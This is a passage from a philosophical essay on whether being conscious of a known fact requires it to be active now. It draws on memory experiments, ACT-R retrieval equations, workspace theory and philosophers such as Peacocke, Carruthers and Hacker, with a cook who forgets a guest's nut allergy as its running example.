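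David Armstrong explained the distinction in causal terms. *Armstrong's Just-so story about Consciousness*, by Stoljar, explains that he analysed a belief in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968) as a state apt to cause a certain sort of behaviour. A state can be apt to cause something without causing it now, so in his later essay "What Is Consciousness?" Armstrong distinguished causally active mental states from causally quiescent ones. A person in dreamless sleep still has beliefs, but they are producing no effects in her mind. He compared them to information that a computer stores but is not using in its current calculation.

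Most beliefs must be inactive most of the time. *Knowledge and belief* (2007), a chapter in a book on Armstrong, estimates that a person has at least thousands of beliefs, and probably hundreds of thousands, but usually only one thought at a time. The computer comparison makes it easier to see how so much information can be present without having any effects that depend on its content. A file takes up disk space whether or not any program reads it. Similarly, the cook's memory presumably has some physical effects in her brain all evening, but none that would keep almonds off a plate.

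The comparison is also incomplete, because a computer's program specifies which item to fetch and when, but nobody has written such a program for the cook.

### Memories that a cue brings back

The philosophers' examples stipulate that the person's knowledge stays the same, whereas psychologists have tried to keep it the same in experiments. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, tested pupils at high schools in the Toronto area and analysed the records of 929 of them. The pupils listened to lists of 12, 24 or 48 words. Before each word, or each group of two or four words, they heard the name of a category, as in "crimes: treason, theft". They had to remember the words but not the category names. Half the pupils in each class then received booklets listing the category names, and the other half received booklets with only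 numbered lines.

Pupils with the category names recalled more words from all nine lists, although the difference was not statistically significant for one short list. The difference was largest for the list of 48 words that each belonged to a separate category. Pupils recalled about 35 of these words with the names and about 16 without them. Everyone in a class had heard the same list under the same conditions, so Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that the two groups held the same information in memory when the test began. They described the missing words as available in memory but not accessible.

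A pupil who saw "crimes" might have guessed "treason" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone checked for such guessing on the list with the smallest reliable difference between pupils who saw category names and those who didn't. Pupils who saw the names wrote down about three more words each. Based on how often people think of such words anyway, guessing should have added only 0.16 correct words per pupil. The actual gain in correct words was more than ten times as large.

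The category names helped pupils recall words from more categories, but not more words from each category they remembered. When a pupil recalled anything from a category that had several words, he recalled 2.32 words from it on average, whether or not the booklet gave him its name. Perhaps the cook would have remembered the allergy if she had just asked herself who was coming and what they could eat.

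The experiment compares different people, while the argument from the two dinners compares one person at different times. Koriat (2000) describes a study by Tulving that is closer to the argument. People learned a list of words and then took three recall tests in succession. They recalled only about half of the words on all three tests. If someone recalls a word on the first test, misses it on the second and recalls it again on the third, the word cannot have left her memory. Her access to it changed between tests, even though nobody gave her any new information.

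All these people were trying to remember, however. The cook wasn't trying, and her difficulty was that nothing set her looking.

### A known solution that few people think of using

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied people who could retrieve the knowledge they needed once someone told them to look for it. They used a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a doctor has a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weaker rays would harm neither. The neatest solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that their effects add up only where they meet. In one experiment, only 8 per cent of people who received no help thought of it.

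Other participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force but not under a small one, so he divides his army into small groups and has them converge on the fortress along different roads. When people had this story in front of them and the experimenters told them to try to use it, 76 per cent found the solution with rays.

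In the fourth experiment, students memorised the general's story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a memory test, and then worked on the tumour problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might give them a hint, 11 found the solution. Of the 15 who were not told this, three did, and Gick and Holyoak think that perhaps only one of these had noticed the connection. The groups had remembered the story about equally well. Of its 43 points, the students given the hint had recalled 32 on average and the others 33 or 34. Twelve of the 15 later said it had never occurred to them to use the stories.

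A further experiment left out the irrelevant stories. Some students worked on the tumour problem for ten minutes, read and wrote down the general's story, and then returned to the problem. Others read the story first. Across both groups, 43 per cent had found the solution before anyone suggested using the story, and 76 per cent had found it afterwards. Pedone (2001) summarises this line of research similarly. About 10 per cent of people solve the problem with no story, about 30 per cent solve it when they must think of using a story for themselves, and roughly another 50 per cent solve it once they have a hint.

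People sometimes make the connection unprompted, so the failure in Gick and Holyoak's experiments is common but not inevitable. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave participants insight problems and later showed them analogous cues without saying they were relevant. The participants used some of the cues and solved more of the problems they had left unfinished.

The students who interrupted their work on the tumour problem to read the story had the problem fresh in their minds, and they had the general's solution in mind for the several minutes they spent writing it out. Many still did not apply the solution to the problem. To use a piece of knowledge, then, a person must not only have it in mind but also connect it to the problem at hand. Similarly, the cook might have chatted to another guest about allergies while she scattered the almonds, without connecting the allergy with the dish in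 front of her.

The cook's task was easier than the students' in one respect, because she didn't need to draw an analogy between distant subjects. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, again compared people with and without a hint, found that the hint helped, and suggested that solving a problem by analogy is very similar to remembering to carry out an intention. The cook presumably intended not to harm her guest, but she needed something to remind her at the right moment what that required.

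### How likely is the cook to remember?

ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking that the psychologist John Anderson and others developed over several decades, includes equations for how likely a person is to retrieve a stored fact. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson et al., 2004) sets out these equations. "Activation" has a slightly different meaning in ACT-R from the one used so far. Every fact in memory has some degree of activation, expressed as a number, even when the person is not thinking of it. The person retrieves the fact only if its activation rises above a threshold.

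The first part of a fact's activation is its base level, B, which reflects how often and how recently the person has learnt or used it:

B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

Each t is the time since one of those occasions. The number d governs how fast their effect fades, and modellers usually set it at 0.5. Each new occasion adds a term to the sum, and each term shrinks with time, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The second part comes from cues in the present situation:

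A = B + cue strength

The cue strength is itself a sum, in which each thing the person is attending to contributes the strength of its link with the fact, multiplied by its share of her attention. The chance of retrieval is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp((τ − A) / s))

where τ is the threshold and s measures random variation in activation, typically about 0.4. When A equals τ the chance is exactly one half.

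Suppose that the guest told the cook about his allergy just once, 100 hours ago, that she has not thought of it since, and that τ is −1. With time in hours, 100^(−0.5) is 0.1, so B is ln 0.1, or about −2.3. If nothing reminds her of the allergy, A is also −2.3, and her chance of retrieving it is about 4 per cent. If she sees the word "allergy" on the jar and this cue adds 1.5, A rises to −0.8 and the chance to about 62 per cent. If the sauce takes half her attention, the cue adds only 0.75. If the guest had mentioned his allergy again an hour before dinner, the sum inside the logarithm would have been 1.1 instead of 0.1, and she would probably have retrieved the fact without a cue.

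| What happens at the stove | Activation A | Chance of retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Told once, 100 hours ago, no cue | −2.30 | 4% |
| The same, with a cue that has half her attention | −1.55 | 20% |
| The same, with a cue that has her full attention | −0.80 | 62% |
| Told again an hour ago, no cue | 0.10 | 94% |

In every row she knows about the allergy.

ACT-R offers an explanation for why the guest and the almonds were not enough to bring the fact to mind. In this theory, the link between a cue and a fact weakens as more facts are connected with the cue. The link's strength is S − ln(fan), where the "fan" is the number of connected facts and S is often about 2. With S at 2, the strength is 2 for a cue connected with one fact and about zero for a cue connected with eight. An experienced cook knows far more than eight things about almonds and about an old friend, so neither does much to bring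 up this fact. A warning label is a better cue if she knows only one or two people with allergies.

These percentages are illustrative. Anderson and colleagues report that the threshold varies substantially from one model to another, and its value here also depends on measuring time in hours. (With time in seconds, every base level would be about 4.1 lower, and lowering the threshold by the same amount would give the same percentages.) *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* presents base-level activation as tracking the log odds that a person will need the fact again. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial by an outsider to the field, objects that researchers use such terms without proving that the quantities match them, and that important parts of the theory change from one publication to the next. Still, the calculation shows how a modest change in the cues can take someone from almost certainly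 forgetting a fact to probably remembering it, without changing what she has learnt.

### Is activation anything more than use?

Saying that the cook remembered on the first evening because her knowledge became active may seem as empty as saying that a pill sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. If knowledge is an ability, as Kenny holds, "activation" might just be another word for exercising it. The argument from the two dinners cannot resolve this objection, because "activation" there means whatever made the difference between them.

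The experiments can answer much of the objection that "activation" only means that people remembered. Sugar is always soluble, but it dissolves when someone puts it in water, and one can check for the water without waiting to see whether the sugar dissolves. A category name in a booklet is a similar trigger, since an experimenter can decide who will receive it and predict from that who will remember more.

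ACT-R goes further by using activation to explain both whether people retrieve a fact and how fast they do so. In a study by Pirolli and Anderson, people practised recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" for ten days. Each person and place occurred in either one or three of the facts that participants had learnt. The equations predict that people will be slower when a term occurs in more facts and faster with practice. Both happened, and the predicted and observed times correlated at 0.986. Anderson and colleagues point out that this correlation does not depend on the two values they had estimated from the data. However, they inferred the activations from behaviour rather than observing them. Someone who thinks of knowledge as an ability can accept all this and add that the equations describe changes in what Kenny calls the ability's vehicle, which here is something in the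 cook's brain.

Another objection is that standing knowledge seems to explain a lot without being activated. Suppose the guest refuses a slice of pecan pie at a party and the cook, who is talking to someone else, isn't surprised. Or suppose that in years of friendship she has never considered giving him a box of pralines. In both cases it's natural to explain this by her knowledge of his allergy, though she may not have thought about the allergy.

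His refusal of the pie is a good cue for the cook's knowledge of his allergy. If she took the refusal calmly because she knew about the allergy, that knowledge was active at the time, even if it produced no conscious thought. It may never have been active in the case of the pralines. If she never gives anyone sweets, her knowledge of the allergy doesn't explain why she never gave him any, just as a lock doesn't explain why a room has stayed empty if nobody has ever tried the door.

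Alternatively, she may once have decided to give him nothing with nuts in it, and the decision may since have become a habit. ACT-R includes a process like this. At first, someone who has learnt to answer "vanilla" with "7" reads the word, retrieves the pair from memory and types the number. With practice, the model combines these steps into a single rule, which is to type 7 on reading "vanilla". The person can then give the right answer without retrieving the pair. This is an exception to the claim that a stored fact must be retrieved before it can guide anyone, and a cook who has fed the same friend for twenty years may be an example.

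The exception is limited, because the rule carries the information and must still become active when the word appears. A rule of this kind can also outlast the knowledge that produced it. If the friend got over his allergy and told her so, she might still leave out the nuts for a while, guided by habit rather than by her knowledge that he could now eat them. So information must become active in some form to affect what a person does at a given moment, and a retrieved memory is only one of those forms.

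### From storage to consciousness

In the 1980s, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed a theory that could explain how the cook becomes conscious of the allergy. As Dehaene (2026) summarises it, the theory holds that the mind contains many specialised processors that work in parallel on tasks such as recognising faces or finding one's way. At any moment, one coalition of them sends its output to a "global workspace", which has a small capacity but broadcasts what it receives to all the other processors. The contents of the workspace are what the person is conscious of.

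*Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2001) developed this into a theory of the brain. In this theory, information can become conscious only if groups of neurons represent it by their firing and have two-way connections with the neurons that make up the workspace. The first condition excludes information that the brain holds only in latent form, in the pattern of its connections or in strengthened memory traces. The cook's knowledge of the allergy is latent in this way while she attends to her sauce. Before she can become conscious of it, circuits for long-term memory must re-create it as a pattern of firing. Signals from the workspace must then amplify the pattern and sustain it, perhaps for at least a tenth of a second, so that it becomes available for speech, planning, evaluation and further memory.

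Dehaene and Naccache illustrate the first condition with hearing. People locate a sound partly by the tiny difference between the times at which it reaches their two ears. The lengths of certain nerve connections encode this difference, and people are never conscious of it, although they can attend to where the sound comes from. Similarly, someone who multiplies 32 by 47 in her head is conscious of the steps, but not of how she gets the answer to each small multiplication.

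These examples fit the theory without proving it. Dehaene and Naccache propose that global availability is what people experience as a conscious state, but a critic who accepts Block's distinction could reply that they have explained only access consciousness. Some neuroscientists also place the neural basis of consciousness mainly in sensory regions towards the back of the brain, rather than in the wide network that the workspace theory requires. It is less controversial that a memory stored only as a pattern of connections cannot affect what the cook says or does until something in her brain changes. A theorist can agree with this without accepting the whole workspace theory.

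Plato's bird-keeper and Aristotle's phrase "at will" both raise the problem of how the right memory gets activated. The cook would apparently have to be thinking of the allergy already to pick it out as relevant. Adding a chooser inside the mind doesn't solve the problem, because the chooser would also need to know what was relevant.

Neither ACT-R nor the workspace theory includes such a chooser. In ACT-R, whatever the person is attending to raises the activation of everything linked with it, relevant or not, and she can retrieve the facts that end up above the threshold. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that random fluctuations in workspace neurons produce candidate patterns, and that the current situation, goals and rewards favour some of them. Both accounts require something to be active already, but it can be the sight of the guest or the aim of making a good dinner rather than the allergy.

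However, such a process follows links between things, and links are an imperfect guide to what matters. Gick and Holyoak's study is evidence of this. If relevance alone brought memories to mind, the students would have thought of the general's story as soon as they read about the tumour. Gick and Holyoak suggest that people may sometimes search their memories on purpose, using a description of the problem as a cue. They also note that testing each stored item in turn would have been easy for students with only three stories to consider, but would be impractical in everyday life. The objection is right that the mind has no general way of choosing what is relevant before it retrieves anything. It often retrieves the wrong thing, or nothing, which is why the almonds ended up on the dish.

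### Activation without awareness

Knowledge can be activated without becoming conscious. The clearest evidence comes from priming, in which one stimulus changes how a person responds to a later one. If experimenters show a word or number very briefly and mask it with other stimuli just before and after, people may report not seeing it, yet it can affect what they do next.

Dehaene, Naccache and their colleagues asked people to decide whether a number on a screen was larger or smaller than five, and showed a masked number just before it. People answered faster when the masked number was closer in value to the visible one. If the instructions assigned the right hand to numbers above five, a masked number above five made right-hand responses faster, and brain measurements showed the motor cortex preparing a movement before the person responded. The participants already knew that nine is larger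 than five. When a masked nine activated this knowledge, their brains began to prepare a hand movement, although they were unaware that a nine had appeared.

To test whether people were really unaware of a masked stimulus, researchers can ask them to guess whether it was present. Dehaene and Naccache discuss how to interpret the results. People who guess no better than chance probably had no conscious information about the stimulus, but those who do a little better might have been influenced by unconscious processing. Dehaene and Naccache therefore treat people's own reports as the crucial measure. The boundary between seeing and not seeing is not perfectly sharp, since some participants describe a masked number shown for 40 or 50 thousandths of a second as a glimpse that slipped away. Patients who neglect the left side of space after brain damage provide a different kind of evidence. Some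 deny seeing a picture there and cannot say what it shows, yet it speeds their response to a related word as much as a picture on the right does.

People can also be conscious of a cue without noticing its effect on them. Gick and Holyoak describe an experiment by Norman Maier in which the solution to a puzzle was to make a hanging string swing like a pendulum. The experimenter set one of the strings moving by brushing against it, as if by accident. This often led people to the solution, but they rarely reported having used the hint. The result is weaker than masked priming because people had seen the string move. It shows only that a person may not know what brought an idea to mind.

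Dehaene and Naccache report that the influence of a masked prime usually drops to almost nothing within a few hundred milliseconds. In recordings from monkeys, neurons that respond to faces fired for about 50 milliseconds when a briefly shown face was followed by a mask, and for up to 350 milliseconds when it wasn't. Dehaene and Naccache infer that people need consciousness to keep information active for longer without a stimulus. Unseen stimuli can sometimes have effects much later, but they attribute these to lasting changes in connections, which store new information, rather than to continued activation. If a memory behaves like a masked prime, any brief activation of the cook's knowledge of the allergy as she opened the jar would have ended before she reached the dish.

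The skater who steers round thin ice while arguing about politics seems to count against this, since the ice guides her without her thinking of it. Dehaene and Naccache's view can accommodate her, because they hold that a person can consciously set up a new way of responding and then apply it unconsciously, as participants did once they had understood the instruction about the right hand. The skater could have decided last week to keep away from the boathouse, and the sight of it might now be enough to make her turn. But the participants had received their instruction only moments before, and no masked-priming experiment has tested whether a week-old decision can work the same way.

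Dehaene and Naccache also describe an experiment in which people saw the word RED or GREEN and then had to name the colour of a string of symbols, which was either red or green. Normally people respond faster when the word and the colour match. Here the two differed on three quarters of the trials, so anyone who noticed the pattern could expect the opposite colour. When people could see the words, they used this pattern and responded faster when the word and colour differed. When a mask hid the words, people were again faster when the two matched. The hidden words still influenced the response, but people could not use them to predict the opposite colour.

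Dehaene and Naccache tentatively generalise from this result that people need consciousness to inhibit a routine and follow a new plan. If the cook always finishes this dish with almonds, she needed to inhibit that routine and leave them out. Faintly activated knowledge of the allergy might have made her reach for the jar a little more slowly, but on their account she had to become conscious of the allergy to put the jar back.

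## Whether being conscious of a fact must be something happening now

If the cook had remembered the allergy in time, she would probably have said that the thought struck her as she reached for the jar. But people are often conscious of a fact without the thought striking them. A speaker whose workshop has started late is conscious all afternoon that time is short. She drops an anecdote, cuts the coffee break and answers questions briskly, but she does not spend three hours thinking "time is short". A driver telling his passenger a story brakes for a red light without pausing the story. A widow lays the table for one and lets the telephone ring. Her husband's death affects everything she does, even though at this moment she is counting spoons and not thinking about it.

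All of these people know the relevant fact, and they seem closer to it than the cook was to the allergy. On one account of the difference, a fact is present to someone when she is thinking of it. On another, she need only be ready to think of it. On a third, the fact must have caught her attention or be shaping how she deliberates and acts.

### A thought that occupies attention

The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke counts some thoughts as conscious in the same sense as pains and perceptions, because they contribute to what it is like to be the person who has them. His examples, given in the course notes *Peacocke on self-knowledge, consciousness, and concept-possession* (2004), include judging that something is so and having a thought go through one's mind. One of his arguments is that a thought can interrupt a person's attention to her surroundings. Suppose a passenger watching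 the fields go by suddenly realizes that she left the oven on, and for a moment stops taking in the view. It is hard to see how the thought could do this if it made no difference to her conscious life.

Peacocke adds that a thought can occupy someone's attention without being what she attends to. The passenger is thinking about her oven, not examining her own thought. So a person can be conscious of a fact in this way without studying her own mind.

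He also holds that a conscious state can give a person a reason directly. A pain gives her a reason to pull her hand away, and she does not first have to conclude that she is in pain. Peacocke uses this idea to explain how people know what they believe. When someone asks a woman who she thinks was prime minister in a certain year, she recalls a name and judges that it was that person. Her conscious judgement then gives her a reason to say that she believes it. Similarly, if it had struck the cook that her guest was allergic, that would have given her a reason to put the jar back, and she would not have had to think about herself to have that reason.

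Peacocke describes conscious attitudes in general, including mistaken ones. An account of being conscious of a fact must add that the thought expresses something the person knows. That account fits the cook's excuse, since no such thought occurred to her.

It is less clear how a thought could last as long as the speaker's consciousness of the time. William James described conscious thought as a stream, and the British logician Peter Geach replied that this description was completely inappropriate because thought is discontinuous. As *Content and the Stream of Consciousness* explains, Geach allowed that sensory processes may be like a stream but argued that acts of thinking are not, partly because they are distinguished by their content. Someone can be halfway through hearing a long note but not halfway through thinking that the bus is late, since a person who has got only as far as the bus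 has not yet thought that it is late. If Geach is right, a single thought that time is short cannot last from two o'clock to five and can only recur.

### Readiness to have the thought

The idea that readiness might be enough comes from a dispute about what makes mental states conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* distinguishes two versions of the view that a conscious state is one the person can think of herself as being in. On David Rosenthal's "actualist" version, a state is conscious when it is causing her to think, without conscious inference, that she is in it. On Peter Carruthers's "dispositionalist" version, the state need only be available to cause such a thought. This higher-order thought is not usually conscious itself, so neither version needs an endless series of further thoughts.

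Carruthers's version has an advantage in explaining experiences that are rich in detail. Someone looking down on a city from a high window seems to be conscious of trees, roads, moving cars and the colour of the sky all at once. The actualist version requires a separate higher-order thought for every aspect of the scene, or a few enormously complex ones, and it is hard to see what purpose so much mental activity would serve. Carruthers's version requires only that the details be available to such thoughts. An actualist can reply that experience is less rich than it seems, since people often miss quite large changes in a picture they are looking at.

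Rosenthal rejects the dispositionalist version because merely being disposed to have a thought about something does not make anyone conscious of it. The cook, for example, was not conscious of the allergy, even though she was disposed to think of it as soon as anyone mentioned nuts.

Carruthers, in *Dispositionalist higher-order thought theory (2)*, considers the similar objection that if no higher-order thought has occurred, nothing seems to have happened to an experience that could give it a feel. His reply relies on a theory that what a state represents depends partly on what the systems that receive it can do with it. He proposes that experiences enter a short-term memory store, which makes them available for reasoning and for thinking about minds. The system that thinks about minds can distinguish how things are from how they seem. Because this system can use an experience of red in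 thinking about how things seem, the experience represents both that something is red and that it seems red, even before anyone actually thinks about the experience. Availability has therefore changed something actual about the experience, namely what it represents.

Anyone who rejects this theory of representation can reject the reply. But even if the reply succeeds, it does not show that people are conscious of every fact they are ready to think of. Carruthers is explaining why experiences have a feel. Like Rosenthal, he starts with a mental state that is happening now and asks what makes it conscious. The person need only be ready to have the higher-order thought, but the experience must already be happening. The cook had no current experience or thought of the allergy that could have acquired a second content in this way.

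A bolder philosopher could drop that starting point and hold that people are conscious of whatever they are ready to think of. Rosenthal's objection defeats the simple form of this view, because people would then be conscious of nearly everything they know. A defender might count only facts that almost any cue would bring to mind. But suppose that throughout the dinner almost any cue would have reminded the cook of the allergy, but by bad luck she never thought of it and it affected nothing she did. She could still truthfully say that she had not been conscious of it.

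Carruthers later drew a conclusion that also threatens Peacocke's account. His 2011 argument, which Peters discusses in *Self-Knowledge and Consciousness of Attitudes*, starts from the view that people know their own judgements and decisions only by unconsciously interpreting themselves. Carruthers argues that this view, combined with higher-order theories or with the global workspace theory, implies that there are no conscious judgements or decisions. The words "he's allergic" might run through the cook's head, but her judgement would not itself be conscious.

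Peters denies that the argument succeeds. Rosenthal's version of higher-order theory seems to allow at least one reply, because it excludes only conscious inference. On his view, someone who unconsciously infers from the spring in her step that she is cheerful is thereby consciously cheerful. By the same standard, someone who unconsciously interprets herself as judging that a guest is allergic could be making that judgment consciously.

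### Knowledge that weighs with a person

P. M. S. Hacker, an Oxford philosopher in the tradition of Wittgenstein, thinks that most philosophical theories of consciousness have lost touch with the word's ordinary meaning. In *Consciousness as the Mark of the Mental* (2013), he describes how that meaning has changed. In the seventeenth century, being conscious of something could mean sharing knowledge of it, a use that has since died out. Hobbes wrote in 1651 that when two or more men know of the same fact, they are said to be conscious of it to one another. By that standard, the cook and her guest were conscious of the allergy together all week.

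Hacker says that, as people use the word now, someone can become conscious of a fact by receiving new knowledge when something catches and holds her attention. She can also be conscious of a fact she already knows, when that knowledge weighs in her deliberations or colours her thoughts and the way she acts. One of his examples, being conscious of the lateness of the hour, is very close to the speaker's case.

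Hacker distinguishes occurrent consciousness from dispositions such as being class-conscious. Jane Austen's Sir Walter Elliot is class-conscious because he is disposed to pay attention to people's rank, which is true of him even when he is asleep. In Hacker's view, occurrent consciousness includes having one's attention held by something, attending to one's own deliberate action, and giving weight to something in a current decision. It also includes cases in which something occupies a person's mind and, as she knows, affects her thoughts, feelings and behaviour.

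*Attention* (White, 1964) provides much of the background to this approach. White examined how words such as "notice", "realise", "aware" and "conscious" differ, and connected being conscious of something with its holding one's attention. Paying attention is different, because a person can decide to do it. Doughney (2013), in *Folk, Theory, and Feeling*, classes White with Ryle as an adverbial theorist of attention. On an adverbial theory, attention is a way of doing something, as haste is, so a man who drives attentively is not doing a second thing besides driving. Hacker's account of being conscious of a fact can be read in a similar way. The speaker is conscious that time is short in the way she runs her workshop, without needing a running commentary as well.

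Hacker denies that becoming conscious of something is an act. A person can decide to look at the clock, but she cannot decide to become conscious that it is late. Nor can she try to be conscious of it and succeed, as she might try to find out the time. Since people can think about things on purpose, Hacker concludes that thinking about something is not the same as being conscious of it. In *The Sad and Sorry History of Consciousness*, he says that reflecting on Julius Caesar's assassination is not being conscious of it.

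If this is right, Peacocke's account faces a problem, because the assassination can occupy a historian's attention without her being conscious of it, but the inference is doubtful. A person can't decide to notice a crack in a vase, but she can decide to examine the vase and notice the crack as a result. Perhaps she can also turn her mind to a fact on purpose and become conscious of it as a result. Hacker's point shows that becoming conscious of the fact is different from turning one's mind to it, but it leaves open whether the thought she then has is consciousness of the fact. Saying that the historian was conscious of the assassination does sound odd, perhaps because people normally use the phrase when a fact bears on what someone is doing.

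Mole (2008), in *Attention and Consciousness*, argues that according to common sense, attending to a thing is one way of being conscious of it, but people can also be conscious of things without attending to them. He asked 16 women in campus cafés to choose natural descriptions of a mother who is woken by her baby's cry but sleeps through similar noises, and they could choose more than one. Twelve accepted that she was conscious of the cry without paying attention to it, six that she was both conscious of it and paying attention, and only one that she was paying attention without being conscious of it.

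Mole calls the survey informal, and it concerns a sound rather than a fact. Still, it is surprising that most of the women found it natural to call a sleeping person conscious of something. Hacker and White rely on ordinary usage, so they cannot simply assume that someone is conscious of what she perceives only if it has her attention.

### The speaker, the driver and the widow

If being conscious of a fact is having a thought of it, the speaker is conscious that time is short only when the thought occurs to her, perhaps a dozen times. "All afternoon" would then be a loose description, like "it rained all week" when there were some dry hours. This is a reasonable reply to Geach's point about duration, but it has an odd result for the periods between these thoughts. Suppose she thinks about the time at ten past three, and two minutes later answers a question in one sentence because time is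 short. If anyone asked why she was so brief, she would explain at once. It seems arbitrary to say that she was conscious of the shortage when she thought of it but not when she acted on it.

Her readiness to think of the shortage of time can explain why she is conscious of it all afternoon. But she is just as ready to think of her own telephone number, which has nothing to do with how she runs the workshop. On Hacker's account, the shortage is special because she takes it into account whenever she decides what to leave out. This account is harder to apply when she is not deciding anything, as when she listens to a long question. Either the shortage still affects how she listens, perhaps by making her impatient, or she stops being conscious of it for a while.

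The driver does not break off his story, so a thought about the light has probably not occupied his attention. On Peacocke's account, he may be conscious of the light without being conscious of the fact that it is red. On Carruthers's theory, his perception of the light is conscious if it is available to higher-order thought, and his ability to say at once what colour the light is suggests that it is. But this concerns his experience and does not settle whether he is conscious of the fact. It is also unclear whether he is conscious of the fact on Hacker's account. The light may have caught his attention without holding it, which counts against his being conscious that it is red, but his knowledge that it is red affects how he drives, which counts in favour.

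A fact can guide someone's action without her being conscious of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes D.F., a patient whose brain damage prevents her from recognising shapes. When experimenters asked her how a slot was tilted, she did no better than chance. But when she posted a letter through a similar slot, she turned her hand the right way almost as well as anyone else. The slot's tilt guided her movement, although she was not conscious of it. The driver is different because he can also use what he has seen in other ways, such as telling his passenger that the light is red.

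Experiments on attention do not settle his case. Mack and Rock asked people to judge which arm of a cross was longer while an unexpected item appeared nearby for a fifth of a second. On average, a quarter of them failed to detect the item. Mole replies that it is already common sense that people sometimes need to pay attention to notice something, especially when it is small or unexpected. A driver usually expects traffic lights at a junction, and they stay red for much longer than a fifth of a second.

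The widow seems to fit Hacker's account best, but he describes the condition in two ways. He sometimes says that it is enough for knowledge to colour a person's thoughts and manner of acting. In his list of the forms of occurrent consciousness, however, what is known must also occupy the person's mind and colour her conduct "knowingly". If occupying her mind means that she is thinking about the death, the widow does not meet this condition while she counts spoons. If it means only that the death is never far from her thoughts, Hacker is relying on readiness after all. On Peacocke's account, she is not conscious of the death at that moment, and people who say that she is conscious of it all day are speaking loosely.

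Hacker does need the word "knowingly". Grief can make a man snap at a colleague without his realising that grief is the cause, and it would be wrong to say that he was conscious of the death when he snapped. But knowing about the influence is not enough. Someone may know that he works hard because his parents were poor without being conscious of their poverty throughout every working day. If his reason for working tonight is that a report is due, he is not taking their poverty into account. The widow, however, is taking her husband's death into account when she lays one place because he is dead.

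This suggests a narrower version of Hacker's view, on which a person is conscious of a fact while she treats it as a reason. The widow is then conscious of the death when she lays one place at the table, but not when grief merely makes her slow at counting spoons. The death may affect everything she does without her being conscious of it the whole time.

### Thinking that something is so

In "Thoughtless Brutes" (1972), the philosopher Norman Malcolm distinguished thinking that something is so from having the thought that it is so, a distinction that helps with the case of the driver. Suppose a dog chases a cat, loses sight of it and barks up an oak. We might say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Malcolm accepts this, but denies that the dog has the thought that the cat did so. The distinction applies to people too. A man who sees his bus at the stop and starts running may think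 that it is about to leave, even though that thought has not crossed his mind.

As he runs, the man thinks that the bus is about to leave. He did not believe this yesterday and will stop thinking it once the bus has gone, so it is not a long-standing belief. The claim that awareness of a fact requires a person to be thinking of it now could therefore mean two things. It could mean that she must have the thought, as on Peacocke's account, or only that she must think that it is so, as the running man does. The driver thinks that the light is red in this second way, whether or not he has the thought.

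If being conscious of a fact depends on readiness to have the thought, the driver qualifies, since the driver could easily have thought that the light was red. The dog does not qualify if Malcolm is right that a creature without language cannot have thoughts at all. On Hacker's account, a dog can certainly be conscious of a cat that holds its attention. It is harder to say whether the dog can be conscious that the cat is in the oak. If Dretske is right, that depends on whether the dog has the necessary concepts.

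Under Malcolm's distinction, behaviour is not the only test of what someone thinks. D.F. turns her hand to match the slot, but it would be strange to say she thinks the slot is upright, since she can only guess its orientation when asked.

### What "occurrent" means

Philosophers usually explain "occurrent" by contrasting it with "dispositional", but they use it for several different properties. It may describe an event, such as a thought that strikes someone at ten past three. It may describe a conscious state, such as a toothache that lasts all morning. Or it may describe a disposition that is manifesting itself, such as sugar's solubility when the sugar dissolves, or knowledge when someone uses it. Hacker adds the condition that a person must be conscious to be in any occurrent mental state.

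These properties do not always go together. When a masked nine prepares someone's hand to respond, the preparation is an event that manifests her knowledge that nine is larger than five, but it is not a conscious thought. The speaker's knowledge that time is short manifests itself repeatedly during the afternoon, though no single event lasts that long. A toothache is conscious, but it need not manifest anything the person knows.

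In "Occurrent States" (2018), Gary Bartlett proposes that occurrent states are active states, and argues that they are neither simply conscious states nor simply manifestations of dispositions. His proposal resembles Armstrong's distinction between active and quiescent states. Because it allows an occurrent state to be unconscious, it cannot by itself explain what makes a fact present to someone; whatever guides D.F.'s hand is also active.

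Awareness in the sister's sense does not need to be occurrent in any of these ways. If Silva is right that a person can be aware of a fact without attending to it, the cook was aware of the allergy all week. Being conscious of a fact is more demanding, because the person must be using her knowledge of it now. Being ready to use it is not enough, since the cook was ready in that way when she reached for the almonds. But the person does not need to be thinking about the fact, since the speaker can take the shortage of time into account between thoughts of it.

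One must also be using the knowledge in the right way. The speaker can give the shortage of time as her reason for cutting the coffee break, and she could restore the break if the organiser offered her another hour. D.F. could use the tilt of the slot to guide her hand but not to answer a question about it. Thinking of a fact one knows is another way of using the knowledge, even if one does nothing about it. The historian can therefore be conscious that Caesar was assassinated while she is thinking about it, despite Hacker's example.

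On this view the driver is a borderline case. If a police officer had been waving cars through the junction, the driver might have driven on while still talking, weighing the red light against the officer's signal. Or he might have braked anyway, out of habit. The more his response to the light depended on what else he knew, the stronger the case that he was conscious that it was red.

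## Whether awareness of a fact requires believing it

The workshop speaker, the driver and the widow all believe the facts that guide them. Suppose instead that as the cook reaches for the almonds, it occurs to her that her guest is allergic to nuts, but she then wonders whether she is confusing him with another friend. She has remembered correctly, since he told her a week ago. But for now she would not say that he is allergic, and she puts down the jar to go and ask him. Was she aware of his allergy while she doubted it?

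The answer depends on which of these claims is false:

1. Being aware that something is so is the same as knowing that it is so.
2. Nobody can know something without believing it.
3. A person can be aware that something is so without believing it.

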